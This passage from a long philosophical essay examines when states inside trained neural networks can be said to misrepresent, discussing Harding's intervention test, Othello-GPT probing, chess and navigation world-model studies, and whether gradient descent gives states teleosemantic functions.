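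Suppose that a is 10, b is 6, c is 1, d is 4 and r is 0.5, and that three animals in ten are needy. A healthy animal then gains 3 if its request succeeds. In one equilibrium, every needy animal asks, some healthy ones ask too, and donors grant a quarter of the requests. Donors have no reason to change because half the requests come from needy animals. A donor loses 4 by giving, and its relative gains 8 on average, half of which counts for the donor. A request raises the probability of need from 0.3 to 0.5, which is 0.74 bits on Skyrms's measure. It doesn't rule out either possibility, so on his account it has no content that could be false.

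If asking lowered an animal's payoff by more than 4 but less than 8, only needy animals would gain from it, and a separating equilibrium would be possible in which only they ask. The reverse code, in which only healthy animals ask, would require much larger changes to the numbers. On Birch's account, a request therefore means "the sender is needy", and half the requests in the mixed population are false. This fits the natural description of the healthy animals as lying.

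The repair requires a nearest separating equilibrium, and often there may be none. Birch imagines a model with 100 conditions and 99 signals, in which 98 signals each indicate one condition and the last covers the remaining two. An extra signal would make a separating equilibrium possible, but nothing determines which of the two conditions it would stand for. It would be odd to conclude from this that the other 98 signals have no content. "Nearest" could also mean either the smallest change in the population or the quickest route to the equilibrium. For K, it could mean the smallest change to the weights or the fewest further steps of training, and these might lead to different detectors.

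Birch's account faces a more serious difficulty, which he calls the partition problem. Before we can look for a separating equilibrium, we have to say which conditions count as different. If leopards and cheetahs are different conditions, the vervets' call is sometimes false, but if "large cat" is a single condition, the population may already be at a separating equilibrium, and the call on seeing a cheetah is true. Similarly, whether K is ever wrong depends on whether we list "cat or raccoon of that sort" as a single condition. Birch's account explains how a signal can be false once someone has listed the conditions, but it leaves open how to list them, which was the original problem.

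Birch has no solution to this, but he mentions that we could treat two conditions as the same if they have the same payoffs in all circumstances. He notes that payoffs in nature vary so finely that few populations would come near a separating equilibrium by this test. The test is easier to apply to training on labelled pictures. If we treat the loss as the payoff, two pictures with the same label count as the same condition, because any given answer incurs the same loss on both. The feedback in training would then set the standard, so cats and raccoons would be different conditions if the labellers distinguished them.

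### The same information, used wrongly

The person in prism glasses who reaches left for a cup on the right raises a different problem, because the person's visual states can correlate perfectly with the cup's position. If the cup is equally often on each side and the states always distinguish the two positions, they carry one bit about its position whether or not the person wears the glasses. Baker and colleagues conclude that information alone gives no basis for attributing the failed reach to misrepresentation.

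Skyrms's measure records which condition a state makes more likely, but the result depends on the period from which we take the probabilities, and something other than the measure has to determine which period counts. Let L be the visual state that occurs, without the glasses, when the cup is on the left. If we take the probabilities from the time when the person is wearing the glasses, L raises the probability that the cup is on the right from 0.5 to 1, so it carries correct information. If we take them from the person's whole life, and the person wears the glasses for one reach in a hundred, L raises the probability that the cup is on the left to 0.99, so L is misleading when it occurs with the cup on the right.

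When L occurs, the arm moves left and misses the cup, which is a reason to call L wrong. This also comes closer to meeting Wu's requirement that misrepresentation be a failure by the standards of the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. Baker and colleagues say that the wearer makes such errors at least initially. Suppose the wearer later adapts but the visual states stay the same. L still occurs when the cup is on the right, but now the arm moves right and the hand finds the cup.

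## Tests for misrepresentation inside trained networks, 2022 to 2026

A person wearing prism glasses misses a cup on the right because the arm moves left when L, the visual state that normally goes with a cup on the left, occurs. If replacing L with the state that normally goes with a cup on the right led the hand to the cup, that would be a good reason to blame L for the miss. Researchers can't practically make such a precise change in a brain, but they can in a neural network. The philosopher Harding (2023) builds a test for misrepresentation on this idea in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*.

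### Harding's three criteria

Harding starts with a system that performs a task. A task consists of a set of inputs and a goodness measure, which scores outputs as better or worse, as the loss does. She then divides the system at one layer into an encoder, which turns an input into a state at that layer, and a decoder, which turns that state into an output. In the cat detector's network, the encoder turns a picture into a state in which K fires or doesn't, and the decoder turns that state into a caption.

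Suppose a researcher claims that the states at this layer represent some property of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for such a claim:

1. Information: the states carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

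She takes these criteria from existing theories, including Shea's, and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient for representation.

A network's states carry information about a property if a probe can predict the property from them on inputs it wasn't trained on. The mutual information between the states and the property is at least the initial uncertainty about the property minus the probe's average loss. A probe that sees only whether K fires can reduce its loss when predicting cats to about 0.07 bits, at which point this lower bound equals the full 0.40 bits of mutual information between K and cats.

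To test whether the decoder uses the information, researchers remove it and see whether the output gets worse. This is difficult because nobody knows how the decoder reads the state. Engineers can list every multiplication it carries out, but they can't tell from the list which numbers it treats as marking a noun. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the decoder. She considers every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the decoder reads the property. For example, one might admit only linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, because there is some evidence that networks often read information this way.

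An ablate intervention changes a state so that all of these probes become less certain about the property. As a control, probes for every other property must keep giving nearly the same predictions. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention on grammatical number changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was using information about number. If it changes the continuation to "was" instead, the output may be worse, but the intervention has probably disturbed information about tense.

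To state the control condition exactly, Harding uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [ p(z) / q(z) ]

The divergence is zero when the distributions p and q are the same, and it grows as q assigns less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. The control condition requires the divergence between each probe's predictions before and after the change to be close to zero.

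A modify intervention also meets the control condition, but it moves the probes' predictions about the property towards a chosen target. For every stand-in probe, the divergence between the target and the prediction must be smaller after the intervention than before. A correct intervention is a modify intervention whose target is the truth. If the truth is that a word is a noun, the divergence is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to "noun", so every stand-in probe must give "noun" a higher probability after the intervention.

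Harding defines a state as misrepresenting a property if and only if a correct intervention on the state improves the output in the expected way. This differs from having no representation of the property, in which case the network's states carry no information about it for the decoder to misread.

In a 2023 paper, Harding wrote that misrepresentation is precisely what explains a network's failure on a particular input. In a later version, she calls it only one source of failure. The later wording seems right, since a network can also fail when a faulty decoder processes a correct state.

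### "John danced waltzes across the room"

Harding's own example is hypothetical. Suppose that researchers take BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, and fine-tune it on sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it then wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. BERT may represent "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", which would give the sentence one verb too many.

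To test this, the researchers choose a layer and train several probes for parts of speech on its states. Suppose the probes give about a 0.15 probability that "waltzes" is a noun in this sentence. The researchers change the state until the probes give "noun" a probability of 0.9, which reduces the divergence from the truth from 2.7 bits to 0.15 bits. They check that the outputs of probes for other properties, such as the part of speech of "danced", have barely changed. They then run the remaining layers and look at the probability BERT gives to "grammatical".

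| Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| The probes already gave "noun" a high probability before the change | The state at this layer had no such error to correct |
| "Grammatical" becomes more probable, and the other probes barely move | The state misrepresented "waltzes" |
| "Grammatical" becomes no more probable | This counts against blaming this state, though another layer may be at fault |
| "Grammatical" becomes more probable, but the probes for "danced" have moved too | The cause of the improvement is unclear |
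| The same change makes BERT accept sentences with unrelated mistakes | The change probably pushes BERT towards "grammatical" in general |

The last row goes beyond Harding's discussion, but it follows from her requirement that the output improve in the expected way.

A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Later layers may contain backup mechanisms that cancel the change, or the change may push the state so far from its usual values that the network behaves oddly. Harding suggests looking at the effect on the next layer's predictions as well as on the final output. Researchers also can't train every plausible probe or control for every other property, so a real experiment only approximates the test.

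Instead of using a probe, one could use the common technique of copying in the corresponding state from a similar sentence that BERT accepts. Harding points out that this assumes the copied state is correct. The technique shows what would have happened if the state had been as it was for the other sentence, which isn't necessarily what would have happened if the state had been right.

### False boards in Othello

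The best-known experiments of this kind slightly predate Harding's paper. They used the board game Othello because it lets researchers compare a network's states with a known truth. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

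In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer model, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or the board. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memory alone can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

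They then trained probes to read the contents of each square. The best of these, which were small non-linear networks, misread 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. Linear probes trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, which shows that researchers' first guess about how a network encodes a fact can be wrong even in a game with known rules.

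Both groups also changed the states. Li and colleagues adjusted the numbers step by step until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and did the same at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector at each layer, which pushed a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". To measure the effect, they compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's top-ranked moves and counted the mismatches.

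| Change to one square | Average mismatches with no change to the state | Average mismatches after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: colour, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: colour, giving a board that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: disc removed | 2.73 | 0.02 |

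After the change, the model almost always treated moves as legal if they would be legal on the altered board. It is therefore reasonable to say that the altered state has false content. If the disc on E6 is white and the model chooses its moves as though it were black, the state is wrong about E6. The altered state also passes Harding's test, because changing it back would make the output right again when goodness is measured by legality in the actual game.

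Harding warns that the step-by-step method used by Li and colleagues does not hold information about other properties fixed, and proposes adding a penalty for changing it. The low numbers in the table are somewhat reassuring for Othello, because the model's moves would not have matched the altered board so closely if changing one square had scrambled the others.

The researchers, however, introduced the false content themselves by changing a correct board into an incorrect one. Their experiments show that a state can act as a false board and that the network will follow it. To explain one of the network's own mistakes, though, they would have to start with an illegal move, find a square that the probes read wrongly, correct it, and see whether the illegal move disappeared.

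### Whether wrong boards cause wrong moves

Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 112,000 championship games, and it did worse than the first on both measures. Its preferred move was illegal in 5.17 per cent of cases, and the best probes misread 9.4 per cent of squares. We would expect this if errors in the model's internal board caused illegal moves, but the evidence is indirect. The second model had far fewer games to learn from, and those games followed human strategy, so the training data could have raised both error rates without one causing the other.

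Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The reverse would be expected if the model computed the board first and derived the moves from it. Towards the end of the game, the probes also became less accurate, and in a growing share of positions no layer contained an entirely correct board. This may be because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then, so a simpler method works. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model leaves the board incomplete because it has this simpler method, or learned the method because it has difficulty computing the board. The represented board still matters late in the game, since changing it then reduced the mismatches with the altered board from 1.99 to 0.11.

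These endgames also show a limit of Harding's definition. Suppose a state is wrong about one disc, but the model correctly outputs all the legal moves by the other method. Correcting the disc can't improve an output that is already right, so by her definition the state doesn't misrepresent the disc. Harding says an incorrect state will typically, though not always, make the output worse. But her definition excludes harmless errors, even though many ordinary errors are harmless.

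Chess offers more natural mistakes to study. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on six collections of games, using four training methods. An opponent program played White against each model, always making legal moves, and succeeded if the model replied with an illegal one. All 24 models made at least one illegal move. In the most effective attack, the program chose whichever move made the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply, and it succeeded in at least 97 per cent of games against the twelve models trained on random games.

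Balogh and Jelasity used another attack to test whether illegal moves come from a wrong internal board. They trained a probe to read the board from each model's last layer, then had the program choose the moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. If wrong boards were the usual cause of illegal moves, this attack should have produced more illegal moves than random play. It produced fewer for all twelve models trained on random games. Against an ordinary next-move model trained on 10 million games, for example, random play led to an illegal reply in 67 per cent of games, and the attack did so in 54 per cent.

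Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in most of their models, the board that the probe reads has no causal role in predicting the next move. If they are right, that board fails Harding's second criterion, and a wrong reading is not a misrepresentation that could explain an illegal move. The models may still have another record of the board. The last layer is a poor place to look, because a network may have finished using the board by then. In Othello-GPT, the non-linear probes made more mistakes at the last layer (4.6 per cent) than at the one before it (1.7 per cent), and the successful changes began several layers earlier.

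Balogh and Jelasity also trained half of their models to output the board state as well as predict moves. This made little difference to the most effective attack, which succeeded in 97.2 per cent of games against the ordinary model trained on 10 million random games and 97.6 per cent against the version that also output the board. A network can evidently learn to produce a record of the board without relying on it.

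### Incomplete maps

A network may have learned very little about the underlying situation even if nearly all its outputs are valid. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

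Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same situation, the model should allow the same continuations after both, and if they lead to different situations, the allowed continuations should differ. They applied these tests to models trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was valid nearly every time, and their states seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But the map they reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also failed when detours forced them off their chosen path. Models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles also did well on some tasks but were far from recovering the true rules.

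Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about Othello. They trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in linking the models' features to the board without supervision. They also found that different models learned very similar features. These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because a network's state can carry nearly complete information about the board while the network uses only part of it.

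A model's map can be incomplete without being false. Suppose a model allows the same continuations at two intersections, one on Broadway and one on Fifth Avenue. Its state might mean "Broadway" and be false on Fifth Avenue. It might mean "Broadway or Fifth Avenue" and be true in both places, which is the disjunction problem again. Or the model might have no state for its location that later layers use. The tests that Vafa and colleagues propose use only the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities. Changing the model's states could rule out the third, but choosing between the first two requires a reason to prefer one description of the state's content.

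### A network that almost follows an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, looks for such a reason in the algorithm that a network carries out. Its main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

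1. B₁ records whether the first two objects are the same.
2. B₂ records whether the second two objects are the same.
3. The output is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value, and "no" otherwise.

A network implements this algorithm if there is a mapping from its states to B₁ and B₂ that also holds under intervention. Suppose both faces are smiling, and researchers change the network's state to the one that maps to "B₂: different". The output should then change exactly as changing B₂ in the algorithm would change it. Geiger and colleagues had earlier found such a mapping for a trained network. No group of individual units corresponded to B₁ or B₂, but they found the algorithm after rotating the space of activation vectors, which means describing the same states with a different set of axes.

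On this account, a state gets its content from its place in the algorithm. The part of the network that maps to B₂ represents whether the two faces match because it responds to the faces and affects the output as B₂ does in the algorithm. The account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, so it explains only the content of the states between them.

Error becomes possible when the network fits the simple algorithm almost perfectly. Suppose there are ten faces, and so 100 ordered pairs, and the network treats 99 of them correctly. Given the remaining pair, a frown followed by a wink, it enters the state that normally goes with matching faces and gives the wrong answer. If the network is following the simple algorithm, that state is false. But the network perfectly implements a rival algorithm, in which B₂ records whether the faces match or are a frown followed by a wink,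 and under that algorithm the state is true. The paper acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the network implements only the rival, and that misrepresentation seems possible only if one prefers an algorithm that fits less well.

It suggests two reasons for that preference. One is that the larger system may treat its wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the simple algorithm acts as an ideal towards which the network moves. Li and colleagues report something like this in Othello-GPT. When they changed the represented colour of one disc at the fifth layer only, the sixth layer restored the true colour. But the sixth layer also had access to unchanged states from earlier in the game and may just have recomputed the colour from those, which doesn't require the network to detect an error.

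The other reason is that simpler algorithms may predict better. If a child who learned the task with faces is shown arrows instead, the simple algorithm predicts success as soon as the child can tell up from down. The paper cites work from 2025 in which finding a network's algorithm helped researchers predict how it would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. This is a good reason to look for algorithms, but a weaker reason to prefer the simple one to its rival. Both make the same predictions about arrows, and the rival is right about the frown and the wink, where they differ. The simple algorithm would predict better only if further training were likely to remove the exception. In that case, the exception would be an error because of the feedback in training, not because of the network's present workings.

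A 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that if researchers may use any mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's variables, however complicated, then under some mild assumptions a sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Researchers could then credit the same network with many different intermediate contents. Sutter and colleagues found the required mappings very hard to learn in practice. Allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations, reduces the problem, and one can defend this restriction by arguing that later layers can easily read information in that form. But even with a simple mapping, researchers must still choose between the simple algorithm and its rival.

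### Who sets the goodness measure

Harding's test faces the same difficulty, because the experimenter chooses how to measure whether an output is good. Suppose K fires on a raccoon. If K controls a pet door, a correct intervention for the property "cat" would improve the output by keeping the door shut, so K misrepresented the raccoon as a cat. But the same intervention would make K miss a visitor if its job were to count furry visitors to a garden, and in that case K did not misrepresent the raccoon.

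The researcher must also choose which properties to hold fixed to meet the control condition. K either fires or doesn't, so any change that makes the probes read "no cat" also makes them read "no cat or raccoon of that sort". No intervention on K can correct what it indicates about cats while holding the disjunctive property fixed, so the test can't find an error even in the pet door unless that property is left uncontrolled. Harding says the properties to control for depend on which explanations a researcher wants to evaluate. She accepts that when two properties can't be separated in this way, it may be indeterminate which of them the states represent.

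Her notion of representation is "task-relative", and she openly stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a language model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. She gives two reasons for setting that question aside. First, even if philosophers showed that models can represent the world, researchers would still need a way to find out which features of the world a given state represents. Second, representational explanations would still be useful if no task belonged to a model independently of its interpreters, and someone would have to say what makes those explanations good or bad.

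Harding intends followers of different theories to add their own standards of correctness. Someone who agrees with Shea could replace the stipulated task with a task function, though it isn't obvious which stage of a language model's training would provide that function. Someone who agrees with Neander would usually deny that a state is false when the encoder works properly and only the input is unfamiliar. The test can't show which of them is right, since each would apply it with a different standard.

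This division of labour is reasonable, because the experiment can still come out either way once somebody has fixed the task and the properties to control for. BERT might still classify the sentence about waltzes as ungrammatical even when the probes firmly read "noun", and the proposed explanation would then be wrong. An engineer who wants to repair a grammar checker already has a standard and needs to know only which state causes the error. But a positive result would show only that BERT's state was wrong for judging grammar. If the task were filling in missing words, as in BERT's original training, the same state might lead to better guesses than the corrected one, and the correction would count as damage.

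## Whether training counts as a selection history, 2023 to 2026

Harding's test lets the researcher choose the task, but teleosemantics might make that choice unnecessary. If training kept a state because of something the state did, the state has a function regardless of what the researcher is studying. This works only if training selects states in the sense that theories of function require, and selects them for something definite enough to distinguish an error from a success.

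### Whether gradient descent selects

The algorithm that adjusts a network's weights is usually a form of gradient descent, which changes each weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Engineers choose the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the step.

Natural selection needs a population of variants that reproduce, whereas a training run usually has a single set of weights. In evolution, variants also arise largely by chance, before selection acts on them, and many do badly. Gradient descent calculates a helpful change and then makes only that change, so worse alternatives are never produced.

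This is a problem for etiological theories, which derive functions from past effects. A weight of zero has no effect on the output. Gradient descent raises it because of what a larger weight would have done, which sounds more like design than selection. After that, though, the weight affects the output, and if it helps, later updates leave it in place or increase it. The history that these theories require can therefore begin with the second update and continue through the many others used to train a large model.

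A weight that makes no difference to the loss can also last through training, because the slope is zero and training leaves it unchanged. But engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 1 per cent, a weight of 0.5 that gets no other updates falls to about 0.18 after 100 steps. Under weight decay, then, a weight usually stays large because it keeps reducing the loss, which is fairly close to how synapses are retained in Garson's theory.

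Training resembles learning from feedback more closely than it resembles evolution. Dretske's 1988 account and Shea's theory both accept learning within one individual as a source of functions, so neither requires reproduction. An animal that learns to reach for a peanut changes one nervous system, much as training changes one network. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe training as a form of selection through learning, which stabilises the roles that a model's states play. They read Millikan and Neander, too, as allowing functions to come from learning as well as from evolution. They add that engineers' many design choices give models at least as much of a selection history as other artefacts have. An engineer who trains ten networks and keeps the best has also selected among variants in the ordinary sense.

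The idea predates the debate about chatbots. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Umeå University's description of a talk on an early method of turning words into vectors, credits Shea and others with applying teleosemantics to artificial networks from 2018 onwards. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, holds that language-model training meets the requirement of a selective, evolution-like process. Even a critic, Cojocariu (2026), grants in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that training involves genuine selection. Most of the disagreement is about what training selects states for.

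### What one update favours

Suppose that a classifier receives two cues from a picture, a dog shape and snow, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. It multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get z, and turns z into a probability that the picture shows a dog:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With the usual loss for such a classifier, gradient descent gives this rule for each weight:

change in weight = learning rate × (label − p) × cue

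The label is 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 1. The first picture shows a husky in snow, so both cues and the label are 1. Since z is 0, p is 0.5, and each weight rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5.

The dog shape and the snow play the same role in this calculation. If the classifier saw only dogs in snow and pictures with neither cue, the two weights would stay equal however long training went on. Let D be the state in which p is above 0.5 and the classifier answers "dog". After the first update, an empty snowfield gives a p of 0.62, so D occurs. The disjunction problem thus arises within training itself, since D is false of the snowfield if its function is to indicate dogs but true if its function is to indicate a dog shape or snow.

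More varied pictures help. The table continues the same run with two further examples.

| Picture | Dog shape, snow | Label | p before the update | Weights after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Empty snowfield | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.50, −0.12 |
| Dog on grass | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88, −0.12 |

The snowfield now gives a p of 0.47, and D no longer occurs. But no training picture has distinguished real dogs from statues of dogs. Feedback can distinguish two conditions only if some training picture meets one and not the other, and no finite set of pictures does this for every pair of conditions.

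The two weights also affect each other's growth, as Garson's theory requires. If the weight for dog shape had already been 3 when the husky appeared, p would have been 0.95, leaving little error to reduce, so the weight for snow would have risen by only 0.05 instead of 0.5.

We might settle D's content by asking what caused the feedback. The labeller wrote "dog" because of the dog, not the snow. On Shea's theory, this favours "dog" even after a single update, because D's correlation with dogs directly explains why the classifier's answers were right, while its correlation with snow explains this only if we add that the dogs were standing in snow. Neander looks instead at what the system came to respond to. After one update, it responds to both dog shapes and snow, so the snowfield produces no error.

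Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has, because theories of content are explanatory theories like others in science. That may be reasonable when the choice between candidate contents makes no difference to the cases that matter. It is less convincing for D, where the choice decides whether the classifier has made a mistake about the snowfield. Shea's way of choosing also depends on why the picture had the label it did, which appears nowhere in the update rule. For language models, the equivalent question is why the text contains what it does and why people preferred one answer to another.

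### From text to the world

A model that learns only from text never encounters a dog or a picture of one. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether its states can still be about dogs, independently of what readers take its sentences to mean. They propose that such a state must carry information about dogs, and that a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

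They think the condition about information is easier to meet. People's encounters with dogs shaped what they wrote about dogs, and that writing shaped the model. The chain is long, but most people know about enriched uranium only through a similar chain, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

The condition about function is harder, because the loss in pre-training depends only on whether the model predicted the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin's *Sharing our concepts with machines* on whether training connects the model's states to the right sorts of things. They answer by distinguishing the model's proximate function from its ultimate function. The proximate function is predicting tokens, and text alone determines whether the model succeeds at it. But predicting tokens may also serve an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately,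 and success at that depends on the world.

Fine-tuning provides their clearest case. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and rank them purely by how truthful they are. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model. Its loss for one pair, in standard notation, is:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(a) / π₀(a) ) − log( π(b) / π₀(b) ) ] )

Here a is the answer the judges preferred and b is the one they rejected. π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this round of training. σ is the formula that turned z into p for the dog classifier, and β is a constant that controls how far the model drifts from its starting point. The loss falls as a becomes more likely and b less likely, relative to their probabilities under π₀.

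If the judges rank true answers higher, states that carry information about the world will help the model produce the preferred answers, and training will strengthen them for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the world. A model that sometimes hallucinates can still have such states, just as a frog that snaps at pellets can have a state with the function of indicating food.

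The emphasis of the argument changed over three years. The abstract of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 preprint singled out models fine-tuned with human feedback. The philosopher Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model's states are about anything. In their 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that having content is separate from having impressive abilities. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any. This seems right, because a brief procedure can introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little skill.

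The revision also defends a more controversial claim, that pre-training alone can sometimes give states functions that depend on the world. It argues that tracking situations is more efficient than memorising descriptions, because each situation can be described in many ways. If a text could report any of 1,000 situations in any of 1,000 styles, a model that memorised every combination would need a million entries. A model that first computed the situation and then the style would need only about 2,000, provided that the two combine freely. Training would therefore tend to favour states that track the situation. The main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal board affects the moves it predicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, since most text follows no rules as strict as those of a board game.

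The final article, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), states in its abstract that language models can meet both conditions, and no longer singles out those fine-tuned with human feedback. In a 2026 blog post about the article, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call the argument from fine-tuning the most straightforward, and present the claim about text prediction more tentatively.

That caution seems justified, because efficiency favours states that track whatever produced the text. A list of Othello moves is produced partly by the position on the board, which determines the legal moves regardless of what the players believe. Ordinary prose depends on the world only through its writers. If many writers believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model predicts their sentences better by tracking that belief than by tracking what an astronaut would see.

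### Facts, beliefs and appropriate text

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, extends this worry to fine-tuning. It argues that language models face serious and insufficiently examined difficulties in meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words occur together), and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and raters' annotations.

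Suppose that raters approve 1,000 of a model's answers during fine-tuning, of which 960 are true and 40 repeat misconceptions that the raters share, such as the one about the Great Wall. Let T be a state that occurs with all 1,000 answers and leads the model to assert them. T is false 40 times if it means "this is true", but never if it means "people like the raters believe this".

Both descriptions cite something that helped T to persist. The world influenced the raters' beliefs, and those beliefs produced the approval, a causal chain like the one in Neander's antelopes. One way to choose between the descriptions is to look at cases where only one of the two candidates was present. When something only looked like food, it didn't feed the frog's ancestors, so the benefit depended on food and not on appearance. But raters approved false answers that they believed and rejected true answers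 that they disbelieved, so the reward depended on their beliefs and not on the truth.

Raters affect the preference-training formula only by choosing which answer to call *a* and which to call *b*. If they wrongly prefer the false answer, the two answers swap places and the same calculation moves the model towards the falsehood. On theories that derive content from success in training, such as Shea's, the objection is therefore strong wherever the raters were wrong. Where they were right throughout, "true" and "believed by the raters" applied to the same answers, so T's content stays as open as D's was after one husky.

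A defender could point out that developers ask raters to judge accuracy because they want true answers, not popular ones. But this intention supports a function that comes from design or use, not from the feedback itself. Raters' beliefs would match the facts more often if they checked each answer against a good reference work, though the work might contain the same mistakes.

The paper's conclusion still leaves room for misrepresentation. If T means that people believe a claim, it is false when it occurs with a claim they reject. A state that represents certain words as occurring together is false if they don't. But the conclusion changes which outputs involve an error. On the ICML paper's view, a model that confidently repeats a popular myth may have correctly represented its subject matter, which is human belief. The paper adds that, at least in the case of understanding, a system may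 not need states about the world to have competence relevant to the world.

Cojocariu's objection is more general. What a frog's state is about and what determines whether the frog eats are both in the pond. For a language model, he argues, selection acts on text, raters set the standard of success, and the task is to produce suitable language. The raters have their own experience of the world, but they judge an answer against their beliefs, and the model receives only a number. In his view, the model's connection to the world is derived from theirs.

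A borrowed standard doesn't seem to be enough to rule out content about the world. A handler decides when a sniffer dog gets a treat, yet it is natural to say that the dog's states are about explosives, not the handler's opinions. But the dog can smell the explosives, and Cojocariu also requires such contact. A frog's detector stops firing when the fly is removed, whereas a text-trained model's state for "fire" changes only with the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer with the example of uranium. Cojocariu's view of language rules out that answer for a model, because he thinks words can refer only for speakers whose learning began with experience of things. This goes well beyond what theories of function require, and those who accept such theories have no obvious reason to agree.

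Cojocariu also imagines settlers on Mars who bring an Earth-trained model with them. There is no breathable air outside their shelters, and their language soon adapts, but the model still generates advice to step outside for fresh air. He takes this to show that the model's states only ever tracked text about a world. On a theory of function, though, this looks like ordinary misrepresentation, as with the magnetic bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere. A state whose function depends on conditions on Earth should fail on Mars, and that failure isn't evidence that it lacked content.

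Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a different conclusion without relying on selection. He treats the whole model as something people use to learn about something else, as they use a city map. On one view he considers, norms of appropriate use determine what a map represents, so a map of Lisbon with a wrong street misrepresents Lisbon, while a tourist who follows it in Brussels is misusing it. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" text, which its makers construct by removing insults and duplicated paragraphs from the training data, filtering out texts too unlike trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and fine-tuning the model towards answers that people would rate well.

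If Ruyant is right, a model's fluent false answer misrepresents its target only if the makers' norms exclude such answers. A false sentence in a story that a user asked for may be appropriate. But his claim is about the model as a whole, and it leaves open what a state at one layer represents. Similarly, a map's makers may decide that it represents Lisbon, but their decision doesn't determine what the states of a machine that helped to draw it represent.

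All of these proposals describe a state's content in existing words, such as "dog", "true" or "appropriate". Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the possibility that a model's contents match human concepts poorly or not at all, because its training and conditions of success are so unlike ours. If so, a state that seems to mean "dog" and to be wrong about a snowfield might correctly indicate some other condition that we have no word for but that was useful for prediction.

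### Robots that learn from their actions

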